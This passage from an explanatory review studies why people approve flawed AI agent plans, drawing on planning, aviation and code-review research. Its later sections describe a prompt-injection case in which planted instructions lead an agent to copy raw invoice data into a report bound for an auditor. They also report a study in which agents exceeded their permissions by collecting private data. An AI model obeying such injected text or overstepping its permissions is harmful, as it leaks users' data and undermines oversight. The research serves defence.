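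Someone who uses the plan this way has a good reason to read all of it, and some of these developers put serious work into planning. One asked the agent why it had proposed two classes (units of code) or a particular folder structure. Another wrote pieces of the code during planning when the agent kept misunderstanding. One developer settled the product requirements first, then the technical specification, then the plan, in order to end up with tasks that a model could "blindly follow".

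These accounts make it hard to believe that developers as a group ignore everything after the first few steps, but they come from enthusiasts. Dhanorkar and colleagues deliberately recruited heavy users of agents, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers. Most also gave their agents small tasks, partly to make the results easier to check, and a plan for a small task has few late steps to neglect.

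As in code review, self-reports can't replace measurement, because people who tell an interviewer that they skim probably can't say how much less carefully they read step 9 than step 2.

### Why a bad plan can look better

A person could read a whole plan and still misjudge it. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can tell which plans will help them. Language models wrote two plans for each of 300 maths and trivia questions. The 126 participants said which plan they thought would help more, then followed one of the two, chosen at random. The researchers could then compare the plans people liked with the plans that led to quick, correct answers.

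The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. Individuals did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen, so differences in personal taste don't explain these results.

People tended to prefer shorter plans. For trivia questions, they also preferred plans that reused more of the question's words. Shorter plans did help with the trivia questions. Plans that repeat the question look relevant, but this overlap was not a reliable sign that a plan would help.

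Balepur and colleagues also examined all 129 cases in which most people preferred the less helpful plan. Even careful readers could not have found some of the problems from the plans alone. One question asked which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team. The preferred plan told users to find the answer with a single search, but when someone tried that, the search engine returned an irrelevant page. The other plan used two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it got the answer.

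Another case weakly suggests that people read late steps. One maths plan was correct but ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the answer. Every participant chose the other plan, which looked tidy but led to a wrong result. Balepur and colleagues think the rounding step may have put people off. If so, participants read to the end and gave a harmless oddity there more weight than a real error in the other plan. But this is only one case, and the explanation is a guess.

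These findings also have limited bearing on plan approval, because the participants were choosing between short plans they would follow themselves. Someone approving an agent's plan usually sees only one, which the agent then carries out. Balepur and colleagues looked at 100 failed attempts to follow unhelpful plans and found that most of the failures came from carrying out a correct step badly, not from a faulty step. They suggest using their records to find which steps mislead people, but they haven't done that analysis.

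### Approvals at Atlassian

The software company Atlassian deployed HULA, the coding agent with the 82% approval rate mentioned earlier, to its engineers for use in their ordinary work. The engineers had to approve a plan before HULA wrote any code. *AppLooper* (2026) describes them as refining plans, reviewing the code and guiding the agent between stages. They reported less effort on some simple tasks but still had concerns about quality.

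He and colleagues' participants trusted 87% of plans, close to HULA's approval rate, whether the plans were sound or flawed. An approval rate of this size therefore reveals little about reviewers' judgment. HULA's engineers may have been far more discerning, since they knew the software and would have to work with the result.

HULA's plans also differ from the twelve-step example in that they list the proposed changes file by file, so an item near the bottom isn't necessarily an action the agent takes days later. Even a count of which items engineers corrected would mainly be evidence about how far down the page they look, rather than how far ahead in time.

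### Stopping early, skimming or checking the request

At least three habits could explain why people approve flawed plans. Reviewers may stop reading before the end. They may skim all the steps equally. Or they may check only whether the agent understood the request, not whether the steps will work.

Stopping early and skimming affect the review of late steps differently. Suppose 100 people review a plan, 40 of them stop after the first page, and everyone who reaches a certain flaw has a 50% chance of noticing it. About 50 people will catch the flaw if it is at step 2, but only about 30 will if it is at step 10, on the second page. Now suppose all 100 skim to the end and have a 30% chance of noticing the flaw wherever it is. About 30 will catch it in either position. Only the first group has a near-term bias, but an experiment that always put the flaw at step 10 would get the same result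 from both groups.

When reviewers check a plan only against the request, the kind of flaw matters more than its position. In the database example, the company asked the agent to move its customer records. A reviewer might object to step 3, which leaves some customers out, but overlook the deletion of the backups at step 5 because it looks like a technical detail of the move.

Checking only a plan's goal can also be mistaken for near-term bias. If a plan states its goal at the top and gets more technical further down, a reviewer with this habit will comment mostly on the top, but would comment mostly on the end if the goal were moved there.

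There is a little evidence that people stop reading early. One practitioner had a one-page limit, and others capped their time, which could have the same effect. The code review experiments make it more plausible that people read later material less well. But stopping early is a poor explanation for the results of *Plan-Then-Execute*, because the plans were short and most people also accepted the one that was missing a step near the start.

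Those results fit better with people skimming the whole plan evenly, as does some participants' view that the plans looked fine. A practitioner who gives every plan five minutes may also be skimming this way, but the interviews don't show whether they spread that time over the whole document.

These studies give the most support to the explanation that people check only whether a plan matches their request. Felder and colleagues found that practitioners often checked whether the agent had understood them rather than whether its proposal would work. The preference for plans that echo the question, in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, also fits this explanation. All three flawed plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* would pass such a check, because they covered everything the user had asked for. In the repair task, the user had asked to be told the reservation number, so the faulty last step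 looked like what they wanted.

It's also a sensible way to divide the work, because only the user knows what they meant, while tests can catch many technical mistakes later. Two practitioners found it especially hard to judge whether a proposal would work in unfamiliar code, and one developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues usually trusted the model about programming libraries they had never used. People in that position may only be able to check whether the plan matches their request.

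Reading further wouldn't always help either. One practitioner described a plan that relied on a network connection made impossible by a restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Nothing in the plan revealed the problem. Another practitioner said some restrictions existed only "in someone's head".

Still, the support for this explanation is weaker than it looks, because people who trusted the agent without reading anything would also have accepted all three flawed plans. The same person may also combine several of these habits, for example by checking the goal carefully, skimming the next few steps and giving up after a page.

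Reading times could help distinguish the explanations. If reviewers stop early, they should spend almost no time on the last sections of a long plan. If they skim evenly, their time on each section should be roughly proportional to its length. If they check only the request, they should spend most of their time on the goal and scope, and hurry through technical sections wherever they appear.

Felder and colleagues logged such times in their experiment with Waypoint but did not report them in the paper or its appendices. The closest thing to a direct measurement of how people read agent plans is therefore still unpublished.

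Those times might not show how people read ordinary plans, because Waypoint highlights important assumptions and decisions and hides much of the technical detail until the reader clicks on it. The ordinary plan modes in the experiment produced no equivalent log. The developers were also working on software they had never seen before, which may have made them more likely to check the request, because they knew too little about the code to judge the rest.

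## How far ahead people follow a sequence of actions

A reviewer can read all twelve steps of the database plan, understand each one, and still not think far enough ahead to see that the company will lose customer records. Psychologists have studied how far ahead people can think, mostly with games and puzzles. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have studied how pilots fail to think ahead.

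### Why thinking ahead gets harder with each step

Suppose a player can press one of two buttons, A or B, and each press wins or loses some pence. Two presses allow four possible futures:

```
Start
├── A: lose 70
│   ├── A: win 140    total: +70
│   └── B: lose 20    total: −90
└── B: win 20
    ├── A: win 20     total: +40
    └── B: lose 20    total: 0
```

A third press would double the number of futures to eight, and a fourth would double it to 16. With *b* options at each step, *n* steps lead to *b*ⁿ futures, so eight presses with a choice of two buttons give 256. Nobody can consider that many one by one, so people have to leave some out.

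In this tree, pressing A first loses 70 pence, so a player might dismiss A and think only about what follows B. This halves the work, but the player ends up with 40 pence instead of 70.

*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people take this shortcut. Its 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen, with two possible moves from each box. They first memorised which moves led where, then tried to earn as much as possible in sequences of two to eight moves.

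For one group, the largest loss was 140 pence, and an equally good route always avoided it, so people lost no money by ignoring what lay beyond it. For the other two groups, the largest loss was 100 or 70 pence, and the best route sometimes went through it to reach a win of 140 pence. People in all three groups tended to ignore what lay beyond a large loss, even when this cost them money.

The researchers inferred how far ahead the volunteers looked by comparing their choices with the predictions of mathematical models. A model that assumed volunteers always looked to the end of the sequence predicted 77% of the choices. The best model predicted 91%. It assumed that volunteers could stop looking ahead after any move, with a separate chance of stopping after a large loss, and that they had a habit of heading towards boxes that had paid well before. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated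 chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves.

Even a small chance of stopping after each step adds up. If that chance is *γ*, the chance that someone is still thinking ahead at step *k* is (1 − *γ*)ᵏ⁻¹. With an invented *γ* of 20%, a reviewer who starts at step 1 has an 80% chance of reaching step 2 but only a 17% chance of reaching step 9. Even reviewers who read every line would then show a near-term bias when a flaw can be found only by thinking ahead.

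In the model, a person who stops looking ahead gives everything after that point a value of zero. A reviewer who did the same would treat the later steps of a plan as harmless.

The shortcut after large losses is probably less of a problem for plan approval. A reviewer who saw an alarming early step would probably question or reject the plan, so it would matter little if they hadn't considered the later steps. The general tendency to stop looking ahead is a bigger concern in the database plan, because its first few steps look harmless.

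In sequences of four or five moves, people found the best route more often when its large loss came in the first half than in the second. This looks like direct evidence that people have trouble with later steps. They may not have looked far enough ahead, or they may have seen the late loss and rejected the route without noticing the gain that followed. There was no difference for longer sequences, but there were too few cases to be sure.

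### Four to six moves in a board game

Planning depth is the number of steps ahead that a person considers before acting. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the most detailed estimates. Participants played a game like noughts and crosses, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The researchers built a model that explored possible moves, dropped unpromising ones and sometimes missed things on the board, then adjusted it to match each participant's play.

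The model matched people best with a planning depth of four to six moves. About half of those moves belong to the opponent, so a player was thinking about two or three moves of their own. The estimate may be too high. Players reported looking less far ahead, earlier studies found lower numbers, and a version of the model that stopped once its decision was unlikely to change also gave a lower depth. People also didn't plan all of these moves equally well. The model's plan was concrete for the first few moves and looser for the rest.

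People planned further ahead with practice. When thirty people played against a computer in five sessions, their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. The same trend appeared among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. Deeper planning explained only part of the players' improvement. Those in the laboratory gained 90 points on a chess-style rating scale, of which the researchers attributed 36 to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention to what was already on the board.

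Another 30 people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned further ahead when they had longer, but they didn't play any better. According to the model, they overlooked more at the longest limit, and this cancelled out the benefit. So someone can look further ahead and still miss what matters. This doesn't mean that slower reviews are pointless, because even 20 seconds is very little time compared with a plan review.

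People can plan further ahead when a task requires it and seem to avoid the effort otherwise, so there is no fixed limit of four or six steps. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) reports an experiment with puzzles that required planning between one and eight steps ahead. For each level of difficulty, the model that best matched people's first attempts planned exactly as far as the puzzle required.

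This is encouraging, but a puzzle player can see when a route isn't working and go back. In the database plan, each step looks complete in itself, so a reviewer who thinks only one step ahead has no reason to suspect that step 9 requires more.

### Following a plan that someone else wrote

Reviewers should be able to follow a plan further than players can plan a game, partly because they don't have to search for a good sequence of steps. A player choosing between two options at each of twelve steps would have 4,096 sequences to consider, while a reviewer who only wants to know what the database plan will do can start with the one proposed. Reviewers also have the steps written down, whereas the volunteers in the experiment by Huys and colleagues had to remember where each move led.

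A reviewer who asks what could go wrong has to consider some of the branches again. If each step might work or fail, the twelve-step plan again has up to 4,096 possible histories, although many would end early because the agent would stop. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* (2025) reports an experiment with three-step journeys in which some moves had a small chance of leading somewhere unexpected. Participants tended to leave the unlikely outcomes out of their planning and to plan fewer steps ahead. This is a sensible way to save effort when only a few points are at stake, but in the database plan, the reason for keeping the old backups is that something unlikely might happen.

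Players can also make up for shallow planning by thinking again after each move. In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (Snider, Lee and colleagues, 2015), people touched disks that scrolled down a screen, choosing between two at each step and scoring more for larger ones. They seemed to trade off how far they looked ahead against how often they reconsidered. Someone who approves a whole plan at once may have no later chance to make up for looking only a few steps ahead.

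The depth found in a board game also does not support a prediction that reviewers lose track after step 6, because a move in the game always puts one piece on one square, while a step in a plan can contain any amount of work. "Connect the live website to the new database" may stand for dozens of changes, while "Delete the old table" is one command. An agent could also split one step into five without making the plan any harder to follow.

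The effect of experience probably transfers better. Experts in the board game more accurately remembered the features that mattered to the game, which may have let them consider more positions in the same time. A database administrator might likewise see at once that deleting backups before the migration is finished is dangerous. People who approve plans for unfamiliar software are closer to beginners. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) describes people judging unfamiliar games by quickly imagining how they might go, without looking far ahead. Someone who asked an agent for help because they couldn't do the task themselves may have to rely mostly on the same kind of quick imagining.

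### Steps that are further off in time

A step's execution distance may also affect how people think about it. *Temporal Construal* (Trope and Liberman, 2003) proposes that people picture distant events in simple, general terms and near ones in more detail. For example, they might think of locking a door next year as securing the house, but of locking it tomorrow as putting a key in the lock. This idea is called construal level theory, where a "construal" is how a person pictures something.

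The theory predicts that people will judge distant events more by desirability (how good the result would be) than by feasibility (how easy it would be to get there). In one study in *The Role of Feasibility and Desirability Considerations in Near and Distant Future Decisions*, Liberman and Trope (1998) let students choose between academic assignments that differed in interest and difficulty. Students gave more weight to interest, relative to difficulty, when the assignment was far off than when it was close.

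If this applied to plans, a reviewer might think of step 9 as "finish the clean-up", which sounds desirable, and pay less attention to how the agent will do it. The reviewer would then be less likely to ask whether the old table still held anything important. Trope and Liberman suggest that the habit develops because people usually learn the details of an event only as it approaches, and can often wait until then to decide. They think people keep the habit even when they have all the details and can't change their decision later, which is the position of someone who approves a plan in full.

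The evidence is now in dispute. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) repeated an early test of the theory across 78 laboratories. In the part about time, 2,941 people imagined doing 19 activities either tomorrow or next year, and chose a general or a detailed description of each. Those who imagined next year chose 9.41 general descriptions on average, and those who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09. The difference was 0.08 standard deviations (95% interval 0.003 to 0.16), compared with 0.92 in the original study.

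Defenders of the theory replied in a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* (2026). They argue that many participants weren't paying attention, that some translations changed the meaning of the questions, and that some instructions about distance were weak or confusing. Their reanalysis and a new study both found an effect of time.

Inattention doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. About a fifth of the participants in the time experiment failed a comprehension question, and excluding them didn't change the estimate of 0.08. The general descriptions also usually sounded more positive than the detailed ones, which may have hidden part of the effect. Calderon and colleagues adjusted for this and estimated that, when both descriptions sounded equally positive, the odds of choosing the general one were about 25% higher for next year than for tomorrow. Time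 may therefore have an effect, but it is probably much smaller than the original study suggested.

This dispute is about how people describe events. Calderon and colleagues didn't test the separate claim about desirability and feasibility. FORRT, a group that keeps a public record of replications, lists one failed replication of the 1998 paper, but that is the same 78-laboratory project. The result for the students' assignments may be right, but the large replication neither directly supports it nor refutes it.

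For most agent plans, the effect would probably be tiny. The original experiments compared tomorrow with next year, or the present session with a few weeks later. A coding agent may finish its whole plan within an hour, and even the seven-day wait in the twelve-step database plan is short by comparison. Construal level theory is more relevant to plans with steps that are months away, such as payments scheduled for next spring.

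### Noticing, understanding and projecting

Planning experiments usually give people the information they need and test what they do with it. In real work, people often fail before they have that information. Human factors researcher Mica Endsley uses the term "situation awareness" for a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Her definition, first published in 1988, has three levels: noticing the relevant things, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next.

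Jones and Endsley (1996) used these levels to sort errors that pilots described in aviation incident reports. The table shows their results beside what each level would require of a person reviewing the database plan.

| Level | What the reviewer has to do | Share of pilots' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | See that step 3 copies only recent customers and step 5 clears out the backups | About 76% |
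| Understanding | Realise that the old table is now the only place with the other customers' records | About 20% |
| Projecting | Foresee that those records will be gone after step 9 | About 3% |

The most common problem at the first level was that pilots didn't attend to available information. *Some Aviation Error percentages in Situation Awareness from Endsley's Article* (2019), a blog post that collects these figures, attributes 35% of all errors to this and another 8.4% to pilots forgetting something they had noticed, often because of a distraction or interruption.

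At first sight, this suggests that if reviewers are like pilots, they will usually fail because they didn't take in a step, such as step 3 or step 5, rather than because they couldn't predict where the plan would lead.

But the count doesn't measure how well people project. A pilot who never notices that another aircraft is climbing has no chance to misjudge where it will be in a minute, so the failure counts under noticing. Suppose 100 reviewers read the database plan and 76 overlook step 3. Even if the other 24 all failed at a later level, noticing would still account for 76% of the errors. So projection could be hard for nearly everyone who gets that far and still account for a small share of the errors.

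Pilots also have to notice changing instruments, moving aircraft and radio messages that are gone once the controller stops speaking. A plan's text doesn't change or disappear, so a reviewer who has forgotten step 3 can scroll back to it. Failures of noticing and memory should therefore be less common in plan review, and failures of understanding and projection should make up a larger share of the errors. The 35% probably transfers best to plan review, because the code review experiments also found people missing flaws that were in plain view.

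People may notice, understand and project correctly and still make a poor decision. The same blog post cites a study of human error in aircraft accidents in which 26.6% of cases involved a poor decision by a crew that seemed to understand the situation. A reviewer might likewise foresee the deletion and approve it anyway, perhaps because they wrongly think nobody needs the old records.

### The wrong waypoint near Cali

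An aviation accident shows how a nearby step can go unchecked. On 20 December 1995, American Airlines flight 965 was approaching Cali, Colombia, at night when the controller offered the crew a more direct approach to the runway. They accepted, which left them little time to prepare for a route they hadn't planned to fly.

The new route went via a radio beacon called Rozo. The crew's charts gave its code as "R", so they selected "R" in the flight computer. But as BAAA's *Crash of a Boeing 757-223 near Buga* explains, "R" in the computer's database meant Romeo, a different beacon more than 100 miles away. The crew activated the selection without verifying it, and the aircraft began turning towards Romeo. They noticed something was wrong and turned back, but they were still descending and mountains were now in the way. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter from the US accident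 investigation agency, puts the crash at about 21:42, about eight minutes after the crew first contacted the Cali controller. All but four of the 163 people on board died.

The error was in the very next waypoint, so its execution distance was close to zero and the crew didn't have to read past anything else to find it. If near-term bias were the only influence, people would check a step like this most carefully. The accident is a reason not to assume that early steps are safe because people look at them first, since someone can look straight at a step and still approve the wrong thing.

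The crew failed to check the next step, but they also failed to foresee where the whole approach was taking them. Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report*, the official Colombian investigation, listed four probable causes. These included the crew's failure to plan the approach adequately and their failure to break it off despite many signs that they should. Another was their lack of awareness of their height, the terrain and the position of important beacons.

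Two of the contributing factors in the report, which Aviation Safety Network reproduces, concern what the computer showed the crew. When the crew told it to fly directly to a point, it removed all the points in between from the display. Tulua, a beacon the crew had to report passing, disappeared from their planned route when they selected a direct course to Cali. The computer also used different names from the charts.

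Both problems could occur in an agent's plan. A short summary such as "Move customer data and remove old copies" would hide the steps in which records go missing. And if the company had two tables with similar names, "Delete the old table" could look correct while referring to the wrong one. Careful reading wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the reviewer would have to check in the system which table the name referred to.

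The comparison is weaker when it comes to pressure. The crew were flying a large aircraft towards mountains in the dark, and the report also listed their efforts to avoid a delay as a factor. A person reading a plan on a screen can usually stop and think for as long as they like. A single accident also can't show how often people miss near steps compared with distant ones, especially since investigators study cases in which something went badly wrong.

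### Critical items near the top

Airline crews go through checklists at set points, such as before take-off, to make sure that the aircraft is ready. In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, Degani and Wiener (1990) studied how crews used these lists and how the lists' design could lead to mistakes. They recommended putting the most critical items as close to the beginning as possible, so that crews would be more likely to complete them before an interruption.

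This advice fits the evidence from code review that people check the top of a list more carefully. Degani and Wiener were mainly worried about interruptions, though, and based their guidelines on a field study rather than an experiment that moved the same item up and down the list. Their work shows that experienced researchers thought late items were at risk, but it doesn't give detection rates for early and late items.

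They also wanted the order of items to follow the layout of the cockpit, so that a pilot can work along a panel without jumping around, and some items have to wait until other people have done their part. An item such as the flap setting, which may have to change when new information arrives, should therefore appear on more than one list, so that the crew can check it again without disturbing the rest of the order.

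Similarly, an agent can't put the deletion of an old table first in a plan just because it's the most dangerous step, but it can mention the deletion in a summary at the top.

A bulletin from the Flight Safety Foundation (1991) describes two views of what belongs on a checklist. One is that it should include everything, because its purpose is to confirm that the aircraft is correctly set up, and the other is that it should include less, because the people using it have limited attention. It is similarly hard to decide how long a plan should be, since each extra detail gives careful reviewers more to check but tired reviewers more to skip. Degani and Wiener advised dividing long checklists into shorter ones, each linked to a particular part of the aircraft.

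Checklists are still easier than plans. Crews use the same ones flight after flight, so a pilot knows what the right answer to each item should be, while a plan is usually new to the person approving it. Most checklist items also make sense by themselves. A pilot can see whether the flaps are set, but the danger of deleting the old table depends on earlier steps.

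## Harm that appears only when several steps are combined

An agent can do something its user has forbidden without taking any step that looks wrong. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a document in which an attacker has planted instructions, and it copies raw invoice rows into a report. Later, it asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. But if the user says yes, the auditor gets data the user wanted to keep private.

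Hossain and colleagues distinguish two kinds of violation. A reviewer can recognise a local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, from the proposed action alone, so its causal distance is zero. To recognise a cumulative violation, the reviewer has to relate the action to earlier ones. The invoice example has a causal distance of two, because the reviewer must know that the agent selected the raw rows and then built the report from them.

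The other two kinds of distance hardly matter here, because the request to send the report is directly in front of the reviewer and the agent will act on it at once. If people still approve it, the reason can't be that the harmful action was too far down the page or too far in the future.

Having someone approve the plan beforehand might not have prevented this harm, since the agent started copying raw rows only after it had read the attacker's instructions. The original plan could have consisted of two safe steps, "Prepare the totals" and "Send them to the auditor". The twelve-step database plan, by contrast, lists all the steps that together destroy customer records, so a reviewer has at least a chance to connect them.

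### Four ways to ask for approval

Hossain and colleagues studied what reviewers need to see by recruiting 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigning 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer judged six harmless and six unsafe requests from an agent, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and came at the end of workflows of up to 12 steps.

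Each interface showed more than the one before, except the last, which contained the same facts as the log but organised them differently.

| Interface | What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | Also the action's exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
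| Chronological log | Also the user's original restriction and all earlier events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | The same facts as the log, with a statement of the combined effect linked to the events behind it | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved fewer unsafe requests as they saw more. Approvals of harmless requests fell only slightly, so people weren't just rejecting everything.

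The log added both the history and the user's restriction, so the drop from 43.3% to 32.5% may not be due to the history alone. A reviewer who doesn't know that the auditor is allowed only totals has little reason to object to raw data. In ordinary use, the reviewer is often the person who set the restriction and may remember it without help.

Seeing the exact details of a command also has limited value if the reviewer can't tell what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and 31 of them involved approval prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. One example was a request to run a script called `setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

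### All the facts on one screen

The comparison between the log and the ledger is the most useful for understanding causal distance because both contained the same facts. The log already recorded that the agent had selected raw rows. The ledger highlighted that event and the next relevant one, and displayed the sentence "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" above the decision buttons. A second sentence indicated that sending the attachment would transfer it to the approved auditor. The ledger didn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with the restriction.

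Participants approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for factors such as task type and differences between participants, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The ledger may therefore have prevented many unsafe approvals, made no difference, or caused a few. Participants also answered slightly more comprehension questions correctly with the ledger (81.7% against 76.7%), but that difference is uncertain too. They decided about five seconds faster with the ledger.

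The study gives stronger evidence that people can approve unsafe requests even when all the facts are on the screen. Participants approved about a third of the unsafe requests when they had the log, and about a quarter when the relevant events were highlighted. Some of these failures may have happened because the participants were volunteers with nothing to lose. But half of the requests were unsafe, and someone who sees one unsafe request in a hundred would probably be less suspicious.

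### Are more distant causes harder to see?

If causal distance matters, people should miss cumulative violations more often than local ones. They did, though the numbers are small. With the log, participants approved 29 of 80 cumulative violations (36%) and 10 of 40 local ones (25%). With the ledger, they approved 22 of 80 (28%) and 7 of 40 (18%). The two kinds of violation came from different scenarios, so another difference between the scenarios could explain the gap.

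The results for violations that depended on a chain of several steps are harder to interpret. Participants approved 7 of 30 with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues see this as a weakness of the ledger and suggest that one statement may be too compressed to explain how data passed through several files. But that rate, 23%, is about the ledger's average for all unsafe requests. The log's result is more unusual, because people using it approved 36% of the other unsafe requests (32 of 90). So the ledger gave no visible advantage on long chains, but the results don't suggest that long chains were especially hard to spot. With only 30 decisions per interface, both results may be partly luck.

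Longer histories didn't clearly lead people to approve more unsafe requests either. People using the log approved 20 of 60 unsafe requests in 12-step workflows and, judging from the totals, 19 of 60 in shorter ones. The study therefore supports a difference in how well people catch harm that is visible in one action and harm that isn't, but not a steady decline with each additional step.

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 code reviews that caught a security flaw with 374 that missed one, all from the operating system project Chromium OS. Reviewers were more likely to catch flaws that they could understand from a few lines of code, such as a call to an unsafe function, than flaws that required a wider view of the program, such as errors in how it manages logins. The chance of catching a flaw also fell as a code change touched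 more directories.

A flaw in login management differs from an unsafe function call in many ways besides causal distance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance. Paul and colleagues also chose reviews based on outcomes they already knew, so we can't use their figures to estimate what share of all such flaws reviewers catch. Still, these were real reviews of widely used software, by developers who had reasons to care about security.

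Software shares some of people's difficulty in detecting cumulative harm. The ledger relies on a monitor that records what the agent does and which data goes into each file. When the agent makes a new file, the monitor treats everything known about the inputs as possibly relevant to the output. In a separate test with scripted cases, the monitor detected 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. Without its running record of what had happened so far, it detected only 16 of the 80. A reviewer who sees only the pending action has much the same disadvantage.

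Even a perfect record of where the data came from wouldn't be enough to judge the invoice case, because the permitted totals also come from the raw rows. The monitor and the reviewer both need information on whether the agent added the rows up or copied them.

### When nobody is attacking

All the unsafe requests in the ledger study represented attacks, but steps can also combine to cause harm by accident. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an office purchasing agent that needs approval for any purchase above $100 and may spend no more than $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90. None of them needs approval, but the total of $270 exceeds the daily limit.

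The third purchase takes the agent over the daily limit, but it is no more suspicious than the first two. If the agent had bought the same things in a different order, a different purchase would have broken the limit. Asking whether reviewers would have caught the flaw at step 3 makes little sense, since the same purchase would have been fine at step 1.

Kurady and colleagues also describe an insurance application that several agents summarise in turn before an underwriter (the person who decides whether to insure someone) reads it. The application contains five important facts, including a large earlier loss that is still under investigation. Each summary is accurate but leaves something out, so the underwriter sees only one of the five facts and, despite reading carefully, approves an application that should have gone for further review. Both cases are invented, so they show that such failures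 are possible but not how often they happen.

The insurance example applies to plans because a plan, too, summarizes what the agent learned while exploring. Suppose the agent noticed that thousands of customers hadn't ordered for two years but still had unused credit on their accounts. Step 3 gives only the two-year cut-off, so the reviewer can't find out about the credit by reading the plan more carefully.

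*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about when agents create the conditions for later harm. The researchers gave 13 language models tasks that they could complete within their permissions, but added tempting shortcuts that exceeded those permissions. No attacker was involved. In one example, an agent that was supposed to draft an email from a contact record also searched private customer histories and a manager's mailbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the more capable models tested, exceeded its permissions in 57% of runs. The rate in everyday use is probably lower, because every task in the study included a tempting shortcut.

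Collecting too much data was the most common problem, and it usually happened 20% to 50% of the way through a run. Agents tended to expand the task or continue past its intended end later, around 60% to 80% of the way through. An agent that leaks data in its last step may therefore have collected it much earlier, as in the invoice example. This is an inference, since Cao and colleagues report when agents took unneeded data but not whether they later sent it to anyone. The timings also come from agents carrying out tasks and may not match the order of steps in a written plan.

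### When the flaw is a missing step

Another flaw in the database plan is that no step makes a fresh backup of the old table before step 9 deletes it. A reviewer could object at step 9, but they would have to check all eight earlier steps to be sure the backup is missing.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well people notice gaps of this kind in an AI model's reasoning. They started with 400 everyday moral situations, each with a picture and a short description, and had a model explain step by step whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. Some explanations were sound, and the researchers altered others by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 participants read one explanation and said whether it contained "a factual or logical error".

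Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so some of their correct answers probably came from general suspicion rather than from detecting the error. In 27.5% of the cases with a missing step, participants reported no error and gave the model a high rating for trust or agreement, about twice the share for the other two errors.

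People were more suspicious when they disliked the conclusion. When the model's verdict agreed with the standard answer, 31% of participants reported an error in explanations with a missing step, compared with 48% when it disagreed. But reports of errors in sound explanations also rose, from 4% to 27%. Disagreement seems to have made people more willing to report errors in general, but no better at telling incomplete explanations from complete ones. Similarly, a reviewer who likes a plan's goal may be less inclined to look for what the plan leaves out.

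The wording of the question may partly explain the low score for omissions. Someone who notices a missing step might not call it a factual or logical error, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing step was too obvious to mention. When the researchers gave AI models the same task, rewording the question to describe the types of error raised detection of omissions from 31% to 79% without increasing false alarms. They didn't test the new wording on people.

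A moral explanation also differs from a plan. A reader can fill in a missing step in an argument and may reach the same conclusion, but an agent following a plan that omits the backup might not make one.

A study of doctors suggests that omissions are not always harder to find than other errors. In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 draft replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and 90% of the physicians said that the drafts were trustworthy. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, between a quarter and a third of each. Four flawed drafts are too few for a precise comparison, but there was no sign of the large gap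 that Park and colleagues found.

Expertise could explain the difference. According to *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception*, people can't perceive an absence directly and must infer it from what they would expect to find. A doctor knows what a reply about a certain symptom should mention. Similarly, a database administrator expects a backup before a deletion and may notice at once if it is missing, while a marketing manager who asked for the migration may not expect one.

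Fox and colleagues' experiments with AI checkers fit this explanation. The checkers compared medical notes with transcripts of the consultations and did little better than chance when asked whether a note had left something out. They improved when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with an omission.

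### The neglected steps may be the early ones

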